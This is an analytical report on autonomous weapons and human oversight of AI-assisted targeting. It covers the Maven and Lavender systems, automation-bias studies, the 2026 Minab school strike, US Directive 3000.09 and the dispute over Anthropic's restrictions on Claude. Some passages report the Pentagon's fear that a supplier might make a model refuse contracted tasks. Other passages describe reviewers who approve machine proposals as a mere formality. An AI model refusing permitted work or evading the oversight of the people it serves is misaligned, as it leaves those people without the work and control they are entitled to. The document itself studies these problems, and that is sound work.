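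Arkin argued that a robot could eventually behave better than soldiers. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until the target was certain, and it would not seek revenge. He cited an army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He accepted that robots could not yet behave better than soldiers, and later supported a moratorium until they could.

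Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, replied that sensors could not reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) he also separated an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm, which software may well be able to do. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth that harm, and Sharkey saw no objective way to measure this. Arkin's governor mostly solves the easy problem, but for the hard one it needs someone to specify beforehand how much harm each target would justify.

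The lawyer Michael Schmitt, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), thought this less of an obstacle. Armed forces already use software to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders could set cautious limits on harm for each type of target and adjust them as the battle changed. This answers part of Sharkey's objection, because a person would still make the judgement. But nobody can adjust a limit if the weapon has lost its communications link, and a limit that was cautious when the commander set it may allow far too much harm an hour later.

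For a weapon out of contact, the commander has to judge proportionality and the risk to civilians before launch and express the result in terms that software can check. The commander might choose a stretch of desert road where scouts have seen only military traffic, and limit the weapon to 20 minutes because a market opens nearby in half an hour. The software can enforce the time limit exactly, but it will not detect whether the market has opened early.

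## Human approval of targets proposed by machines

If a commander can stay in contact with a weapon until it fires, software can propose the target and a person can decide whether to attack it. This form of case-by-case approval appeals to officials who doubt that a computer can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. But the approver usually relies on the same decision-support system that proposed the target, and may have hundreds more proposals to review.

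### From a satellite image to an approved target

The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the main American decision-support system. If a satellite photographs a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse, image-recognition software marks and labels the launcher. Maven shows the mark on a map together with radar signals, drone imagery and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

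An operator then moves the launcher into a workflow, where officers examine it in stages. Maven suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munition. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise relevant documents, as Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Finally, a commander approves or refuses the attack, often after advice from intelligence officers and lawyers.

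| What the approver sees | What he or she can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A marked vehicle in an image | Whether it looks like a launcher, and the age of the picture | That it has since driven away |
| A database entry calling the site military | When an analyst last reviewed the entry | A note in a different system |
| An estimate of civilian deaths | The number of people it assumes | People nobody has counted |
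| A proposed unit, weapon and time | Whether a smaller weapon or a later hour would do | Options the software did not list |

The approver can refuse the target, ask for a newer picture, change the weapon or wait, but all of these take longer than approving it. Software can also narrow the choice. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), a simulated AI that made no mistakes left participants with six, four, two or one possible actions. According to the article, restricting overseers to actions the software classifies as safe can improve results, but may take away the responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer.

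The launcher could move at any moment, so officers would have to decide quickly. Fixed sites usually go through a longer process. The Department of Defense's 2018 targeting manual has separate phases for the commander's decision and for planning the mission. According to Albergotti, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets that goes back decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike.

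Additional reviews of a proposed target give civilians more protection only if they are independent. Four reviewers who each independently caught half of the errors would together miss about 6%. If all four rely on the same outdated database entry, they may catch no more errors than one reviewer would.

### The cost of checking 300 proposals

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 300 targets a day, and 30 of them are wrong. Suppose also that a 20-minute review catches half of the errors and a one-minute review catches a tenth. These catch rates are assumed, since no armed force has published real ones.

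| Time on each proposal | Reviewer-hours a day | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 3 | 27 |

The short review saves 95 hours but lets through 12 more errors, so the long review takes about eight extra hours of staff time for each error it prevents. That is little time if the error would kill a family, but there may not be enough staff. Five reviewers working eight hours each can review only 120 proposals at 20 minutes apiece. They would approve six wrong ones and leave 180 proposals waiting. Of those, 162 would be sound, and these are the delays commanders have in mind when they complain about slow approval.

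Better software can worsen the shortage of people who can check proposed targets. It increases the number of proposals, while the number of reviewers stays the same until someone hires and trains more.

### Experiments on trust and supervision

Automation bias, which the Defense Science Board found among Patriot crews, is one reason a reviewer might approve a wrong proposal. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it in May 2025 among 236 US Army cadets at West Point. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under,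 from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier trials, participants could see enough of the aircraft to spot bad advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. West Point's training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test that.

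Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 44% of trials, which they treat as a sign of distrust. Distrust would matter to commanders because a reviewer who refuses sound targets leaves them fewer options. But the figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

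The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as a sign of well-judged trust. In the experiment, though, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer may trust a bad system as readily as a good one if told that it passed its tests.

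The cadets were answering a survey for a small course bonus, with no lives at stake. The experiment covered errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, but could not test for errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 good proposals in a row may therefore be badly prepared to catch a bad one.

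An operator who supervises many vehicles has to notice trouble as well as judge proposals. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites. One person could manage more than 100 ground and air robots. IEEE Spectrum reported that supervisors were overloaded only 3% of the time in one demanding exercise over several days. This is encouraging, but 3% of an eight-hour shift is about 14 minutes, and overload is most likely when the most is happening. A manageable workload also doesn't mean the supervisor would notice a wrong target.

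Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how changes in the number of drones affect operators' accuracy and workload. They showed 34 people in Britain and the United States seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. A change of two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more. After a small decrease, people often reported a higher workload than when the number stayed the same. The sample was small and civilian, so the result is only a hint that an operator who copes well with a steady group may struggle when another unit's drones suddenly join it.

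### Maven and Lavender

In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. US Central Command later said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, this was the first time it had said so about particular strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. This is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but weaker evidence that the smaller team checked targets as carefully, because 20 people cannot read as much as 2,000.

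*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's score fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article also quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who said that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. Palantir may have improved Maven since then. But if errors at the 2024 rate reached approvers unfiltered, about 120 of the 300 proposals in the example would be wrong instead of 30.

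The most disputed case is Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. Abraham reported that officers mainly checked whether the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

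Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. A longer review would help if officers were approving names without reading the evidence, but if commanders had set the confidence threshold too low, a careful reviewer could follow the rules and still approve many wrong targets. Israel has not published the records that would show which account is right.

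### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, satellite images showed that a fence separated the school from the compound and that the school had its own entrance.

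Many people immediately suspected AI. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts instead. They said the compound had probably been on Central Command's list for years, and that the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets. An internet search would have revealed the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has shown that the school was one of them.

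In September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the causes of the Minab school strike included outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and over-reliance on AI tools, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

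If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by assuming that the record was sound because the machine had not flagged a problem. The West Point experiment could not measure how often officers make this assumption.

CNN's sources had described a different failure in July. They said the databases did warn that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In that case the approvers had the warning they needed, and better software would have changed little. A rule requiring an analyst to recheck flagged targets before anyone approves them would have helped more.

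Both accounts describe haste. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had helped staff cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of locations had been added to the lists of possible targets only in the preceding weeks. Yet unlike a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, these planners were preparing an attack whose date their own government would choose.

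Central Command was also short of people to check the lists. Officials had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, though they later restored a handful of posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. At 20 minutes a target, ten people could have checked 1,000 targets in just over four working days, while one person would have needed about eight weeks.

The Pentagon has not released its findings. In October it said the investigation was continuing, while officials told Bloomberg it had been almost complete for months. By 22 November the government had still not given a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). The claim that reliance on AI contributed to the strike therefore rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished investigation. A separate UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that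 the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed that finding.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

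The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Hegseth had told senators much the same in the spring. Both statements describe present practice, while the chapter is about the future, so they do not contradict the doctrine. But the Pentagon did not say which decisions count as critical. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that existing law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

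Replacing approval with monitoring changes what happens to proposals that reviewers do not have time to check. Suppose the five reviewers in the earlier example again get through 120 of 300 proposals. If each attack needs their approval, the other 180 wait. If the reviewers can only monitor and stop attacks, the 180 go ahead. These include 162 sound targets that the commander would otherwise have lost, but also 18 wrong ones. With the six wrong targets that the reviewers missed, there are 24 errors in total, four times as many as under approval.

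Much depends on which actions the AI may initiate. It might send a drone to take another photograph, which does little damage if the software is wrong, or launch a missile. The phrase in the doctrine could cover both. Civilians could let the AI send the drone without approval and still require approval before it launches a missile.

### How commanders use the time they save

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). They worry that approval becomes a formality. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an overloaded approver keeps formal authority but loses real authority to whoever prepares the proposals. Supporters of meaningful human control, a standard being discussed in international talks, want people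 to understand an attack well enough to answer for it, which is hard to do in one minute.

Commanders answer that AI supports their decisions and does not control them, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems. Automating this work requires no one to give up any judgement, and an officer who receives the file sooner has longer to think about it. Software can also look for mistakes. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies.

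In Iran, however, commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to attack more targets. American forces had struck 5,500 by 11 March, or about 460 a day, according to a Central Command update cited in *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The administration had ordered an overwhelming assault. The software did not require this pace, so a policy body could instead limit how many targets one reviewer may approve in a day.

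Civilian authorities could require a long review for only some targets. Suppose a system proposes 300 targets, 30 of them in error, and 60 of the proposals carry a warning that the record is old. Those 60 include 20 of the errors. Suppose also that a 20-minute review catches half of the errors and a one-minute review catches a tenth. Spending 20 minutes on each proposal with a warning and one minute on each of the rest would take 24 reviewer-hours and miss 19 errors. Spending 20 minutes on every proposal would take 100 hours and miss 15. The shorter process works only if the warnings are accurate and commanders do not override them to save time.

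A headquarters could also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting proposals it knows to be wrong, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. CSET recommends data and evaluation teams for the combatant commands, and these teams could run such tests. If reviewers approved nearly all of the planted errors, their approval would be a formality, whatever their rank. If they caught most of them in five minutes, commanders would have a good case against a rule requiring 20 minutes.

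## United States rules on autonomous weapons

No published American rule requires a person to approve every target before a weapon attacks it. The Pentagon relies mainly on senior officials to review autonomous weapons before they are fielded and decide whether commanders may have them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets out the procedure. In 2026 Trump ordered a new version of the directive, a Senate committee voted to put much of the existing one into law, and the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its software in fully autonomous weapons.

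### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs the review unless its intended use falls under an exemption. The exemptions mostly cover defences against fast or massed attacks, and none lets a weapon choose people as targets by itself.

| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks only the vehicle an operator has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, with an operator able to stop it | No | It defends people on board against an attack that leaves little time |
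| The same gun on an uncrewed vessel, with a remote operator able to stop it | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle |
| A jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force, and its target is equipment |
| The ship's gun with new software that also fires at people on a pier | Yes | It targets people |
| A munition that searches an area for tanks | Yes | It picks its own targets and is not defending anything |

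The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, when the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the undersecretary for research and engineering. Each panel therefore has two civilians and one officer, and any of the three can stop the weapon. All of them answer to the defence secretary, so nobody outside the Pentagon takes part in the decision.

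At the first stage, officials must verify that the design lets people exercise judgement over the use of force and that the weapon can keep to limits of time and area. They also check that the design and the way troops will use the weapon take account of the risk to anyone who is not a target. Developers must have a plan for realistic tests, and lawyers must have done a preliminary review. By the second stage, tests must have covered what an enemy might do, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. Operators need training, a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Lawyers must also have completed their review.

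The directive does not set a fixed limit on errors in testing. For example, it does not specify whether a munition that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for rocket launchers would be accurate enough. The standard depends on how much damage a mistake could do, and the undersecretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

A service cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype if troops will use it in operations, though tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The first review is easier to miss because the directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields. If a company has already built a drone with its own money, officials may review it only once, when the design is finished.

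An approval also covers only a certain range of uses. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside that range. This could delay commanders. For example, an enemy might start hiding its tanks under netting that defeats a munition's software, and engineers might find a fix within a week. If officials had approved the munition for use against camouflaged tanks, the fix needs only testing. Otherwise it may have to go through both reviews. Officials can reduce the risk of delay by approving a wider range of uses at the start, but then they know less about how the weapon will behave in each.

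In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who sit on the two panels can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. A combatant commander cannot ask directly and would have to persuade one of the four to do so. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers. A waiver lifts only the senior review, and the requirements for testing, a legal review and human judgement still apply.

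The 2023 revision mostly made this procedure easier to follow. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that a new flow chart and working group had made an ill-defined process usable without adding major limits. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office receives the requests, told Breaking Defense that the working group assembles the file and senior officials still decide. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged some improvements but objected that the new text still allowed waivers and left key terms ambiguous.

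### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The most important of those terms requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have defended the phrase as deliberately flexible. According to Just Security, the right level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is, where it operates and how it might fail.

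A fixed rule would be hard to write. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would suit a planned strike on a building, but could leave a ship defenceless against a fast missile. The standard also concerns the use of force in general, not each target. A captain who switches a gun to automatic as missiles approach has exercised judgement. A commander who studies who is in a stretch of desert and then sends a munition to search it has arguably done so too.

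But officials can use the phrase to defend almost any design. One official might think it enough for a commander to choose the area and the hour, while another might want an operator watching throughout, and the directive does not specify which is required. Its requirements for training, displays and off switches are easier to check, but they do not cover when a person must intervene.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that American forces are not currently authorized to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that they have done so, but also no known direct statement from the Pentagon that they have not. The directive contains no ban, so officials could approve such a weapon without changing the policy.

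### Approvals, refusals and delays

The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish how many weapons its officials have reviewed, refused or delayed. Congress asked for some of this information in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which requires regular reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Even a complete count of reviews and refusals would be ambiguous. If officials had refused nothing, they might be approving whatever reached them, or developers might have withdrawn weak proposals after talking to the working group. A short list of reviewed weapons could also mean that the old procedure was so unclear that developers didn't request reviews or designed semi-autonomous weapons to avoid them. To find out whether the review deprives commanders of weapons they need, Congress would have to ask for the dates of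 each request and decision, and for the projects that developers dropped or redesigned before requesting a review.

### When a tank formation scatters

Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous determines whether the project needs the review. Just Security's example of a scattered tank formation is a good test of this distinction. An operator selected the tanks 20 minutes before the drone swarm arrived, and the question is whether semi-autonomous drones may then seek out and attack them one by one.

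The argument for allowing it is that the operator chose those particular tanks, and they are the same tanks wherever they have gone. But the drones probably cannot recognise those individual tanks. Software that looks for a certain model of tank will attack any tank of that model, and a type of tank does not count as a "specific target group".

The directive counts homing munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if troops use them in a way that maximizes the chance that only operator-selected targets are in view when the sensor switches on. Whether the drones qualify therefore depends partly on how many other tanks they might find.

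Suppose the formation had ten tanks that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, and the region has one other tank of the same model for every 10 square kilometres. If the formation's tanks scattered four minutes ago, they are within 2 kilometres of where they started. That area of about 13 square kilometres should contain one or two other tanks, so about 89% of the tanks that the drones could find there belong to the formation. If the formation's tanks scattered just after the operator selected them, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres. That area of about 314 square kilometres contains about 31 other tanks, so the share falls to 24%.

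The directive does not specify how high the share must be. In the four-minute case, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the drones are still attacking the group the operator selected. After 20 minutes, the operator has in effect told them to attack any tank of that model in a large area, and a weapon that does this is autonomous. The 20-minute case would be different if a reconnaissance drone had followed each tank and passed on its position, because the attacking drones would then still be aimed at the tanks the operator selected.

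A swarm approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon should therefore break off, or let its operator select targets again if it still has a link. If it breaks off, the commander loses the chance to destroy tanks that would often be lawful targets whichever formation they came from. The rule is more useful where friendly tanks, surrendering crews or farm vehicles may be in the same area.

Commanders can reduce the loss by planning for it. They could use a swarm that officials have approved for searching an area, or get approval for one with both modes, since the directive requires the senior review for weapons that can switch between them. The order could also limit what the drones do if the formation breaks up, such as attacking only within 1 kilometre of its last position and for no more than five minutes. This would make it clear that the commander, not the software, had chosen the wider search.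 Just Security calls for the Pentagon to settle such cases in the next version of the directive.

### The update that Trump ordered

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for the new version of the directive. None seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest one publicly available. An earlier act requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may know more. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so part of any change may be secret.

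NSPM-11 does not state whether the new directive should be stricter or looser. The directive should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test their AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was more critical of the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

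A new Pentagon directive could give commanders much more discretion even if it repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" word for word. In 2023 the Pentagon exempted defences for uncrewed vehicles. If it now exempted munitions that search for warships on the open sea, for example, the armed services could approve those weapons through their ordinary procedures. The Pentagon could also let more people grant waivers.

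### Project Agincourt

Hegseth has moved faster on building autonomous weapons than on publishing rules for them. In a speech on 30 September, reported by The Straits Times, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The same day he created Project Agincourt, an office to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027.

Project Agincourt is small, and most of the money will stay with the armed services. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, it will recommend how to divide investment among them and test a faster way of buying weapons that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together. Owen West, a former marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the project. Vincent reports that they plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end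 of December 2026 and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

Trump can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. But the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Senators could ask at the confirmation hearing how the commander would treat the directive, which does not appear in any of the deadlines Vincent lists.

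Buying weapons faster would not exempt them from the senior review, because the directive applies however the Pentagon buys them. But faster buying could overload the officials who conduct the review. The Army alone wants to speed up work on autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems, among others, and to field them by fiscal year 2028, though some of these may be semi-autonomous or unarmed. If the officials could decide one case every two weeks, they could make 26 decisions a year, enough for 13 new weapons at two approvals each. If the services proposed 20 in a year, the Pentagon would have to delay some, hurry the reviews or grant waivers. A larger staff for the working group would avoid much of this and cost very little compared with the weapons.

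### Limits from Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review into law. Its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026, keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail to it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements:

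- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack;
- the weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and must give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- it must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- the Pentagon's operational testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- the Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

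The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

Accident investigators would benefit most from the records. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the ship's own data showed that the aircraft had been climbing. A munition destroys itself when it hits, so its records would survive only if it transmitted them first or another drone stored a copy.

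The Senate text's requirement for supervision could limit commanders more than the directive does. Nobody can intervene once a munition such as the Harpy is out of contact. The directive allows such a weapon if it stops by itself when it reaches its limits, but the Senate text, read literally, might not. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, so it may not have intended to ban such munitions. The negotiators could settle this by stating whether a time limit and automatic shutdown are enough when an enemy jams the link.

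A statute would prevent a defence secretary from dropping the review on his own authority. But it would be slower to correct if a definition turned out badly, which is a real drawback when the technology changes every few months. Congress could put the two approvals and the register in the statute and leave the list of exemptions to the directive, with a duty to report any change. The administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds, and the office could hardly take on more work after such a cut.

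The bill's prospects are uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A week earlier, a Senate motion to open the way for debate had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. In mid-November, staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise but had not agreed on a Senate provision to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. This command would be much like the one Hegseth wants, but with more limited purchasing powers. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total spending and the response to renewed military action against Iran as the hardest disputes, and neither has much to do with autonomy.

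The bill expires if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027. The autonomy rules might still survive, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, whose bill is the basis for most of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee. Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can also limit what a commander may do through their contracts and the design of their products. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued early in the litigation, says the company's position was that Claude was not yet ready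 for safe use in either role.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced that they would exclude the company, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

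The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. American forces reportedly used it inside Maven on 28 February, in the opening strikes on Iran. Anthropic's terms evidently had not prevented Claude's use in targeting work in which people approved the attacks.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
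|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | The risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | A company that openly enforces its contract terms is not an adversary | Training a model to refuse tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive |

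The California judge, Rita Lin, was scathing about the government's evidence, calling the record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to believe it would sabotage its model.

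The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the ban while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military technology during a war. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban on Claude in defence work remains in place. The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because the statutes define the risk differently.

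On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he thought a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

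### A safeguard or a veto?

People who side with the Pentagon object that nobody elected Anthropic. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can change the law, but neither can rewrite a company's terms of service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that a commander faces uncertainty if the supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

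Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier does not become a supply-chain risk under the statute through "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Seventeen former national security officials backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban. They also warned that the ban could deprive the government of access to advanced models, including one with cybersecurity capabilities that the Pentagon wanted. In its petition, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted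 in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The two sides agree on more than it seems. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic's supporters do not claim that the Pentagon must buy Claude. They disagree about whether a company may set conditions on sales to the armed forces, and how far the government may go in response. Declining to renew the contract would have protected commanders from the conditions. Forbidding every contractor to use Claude in defence work protects commanders from a supplier they distrust, but also warns other companies against setting conditions.

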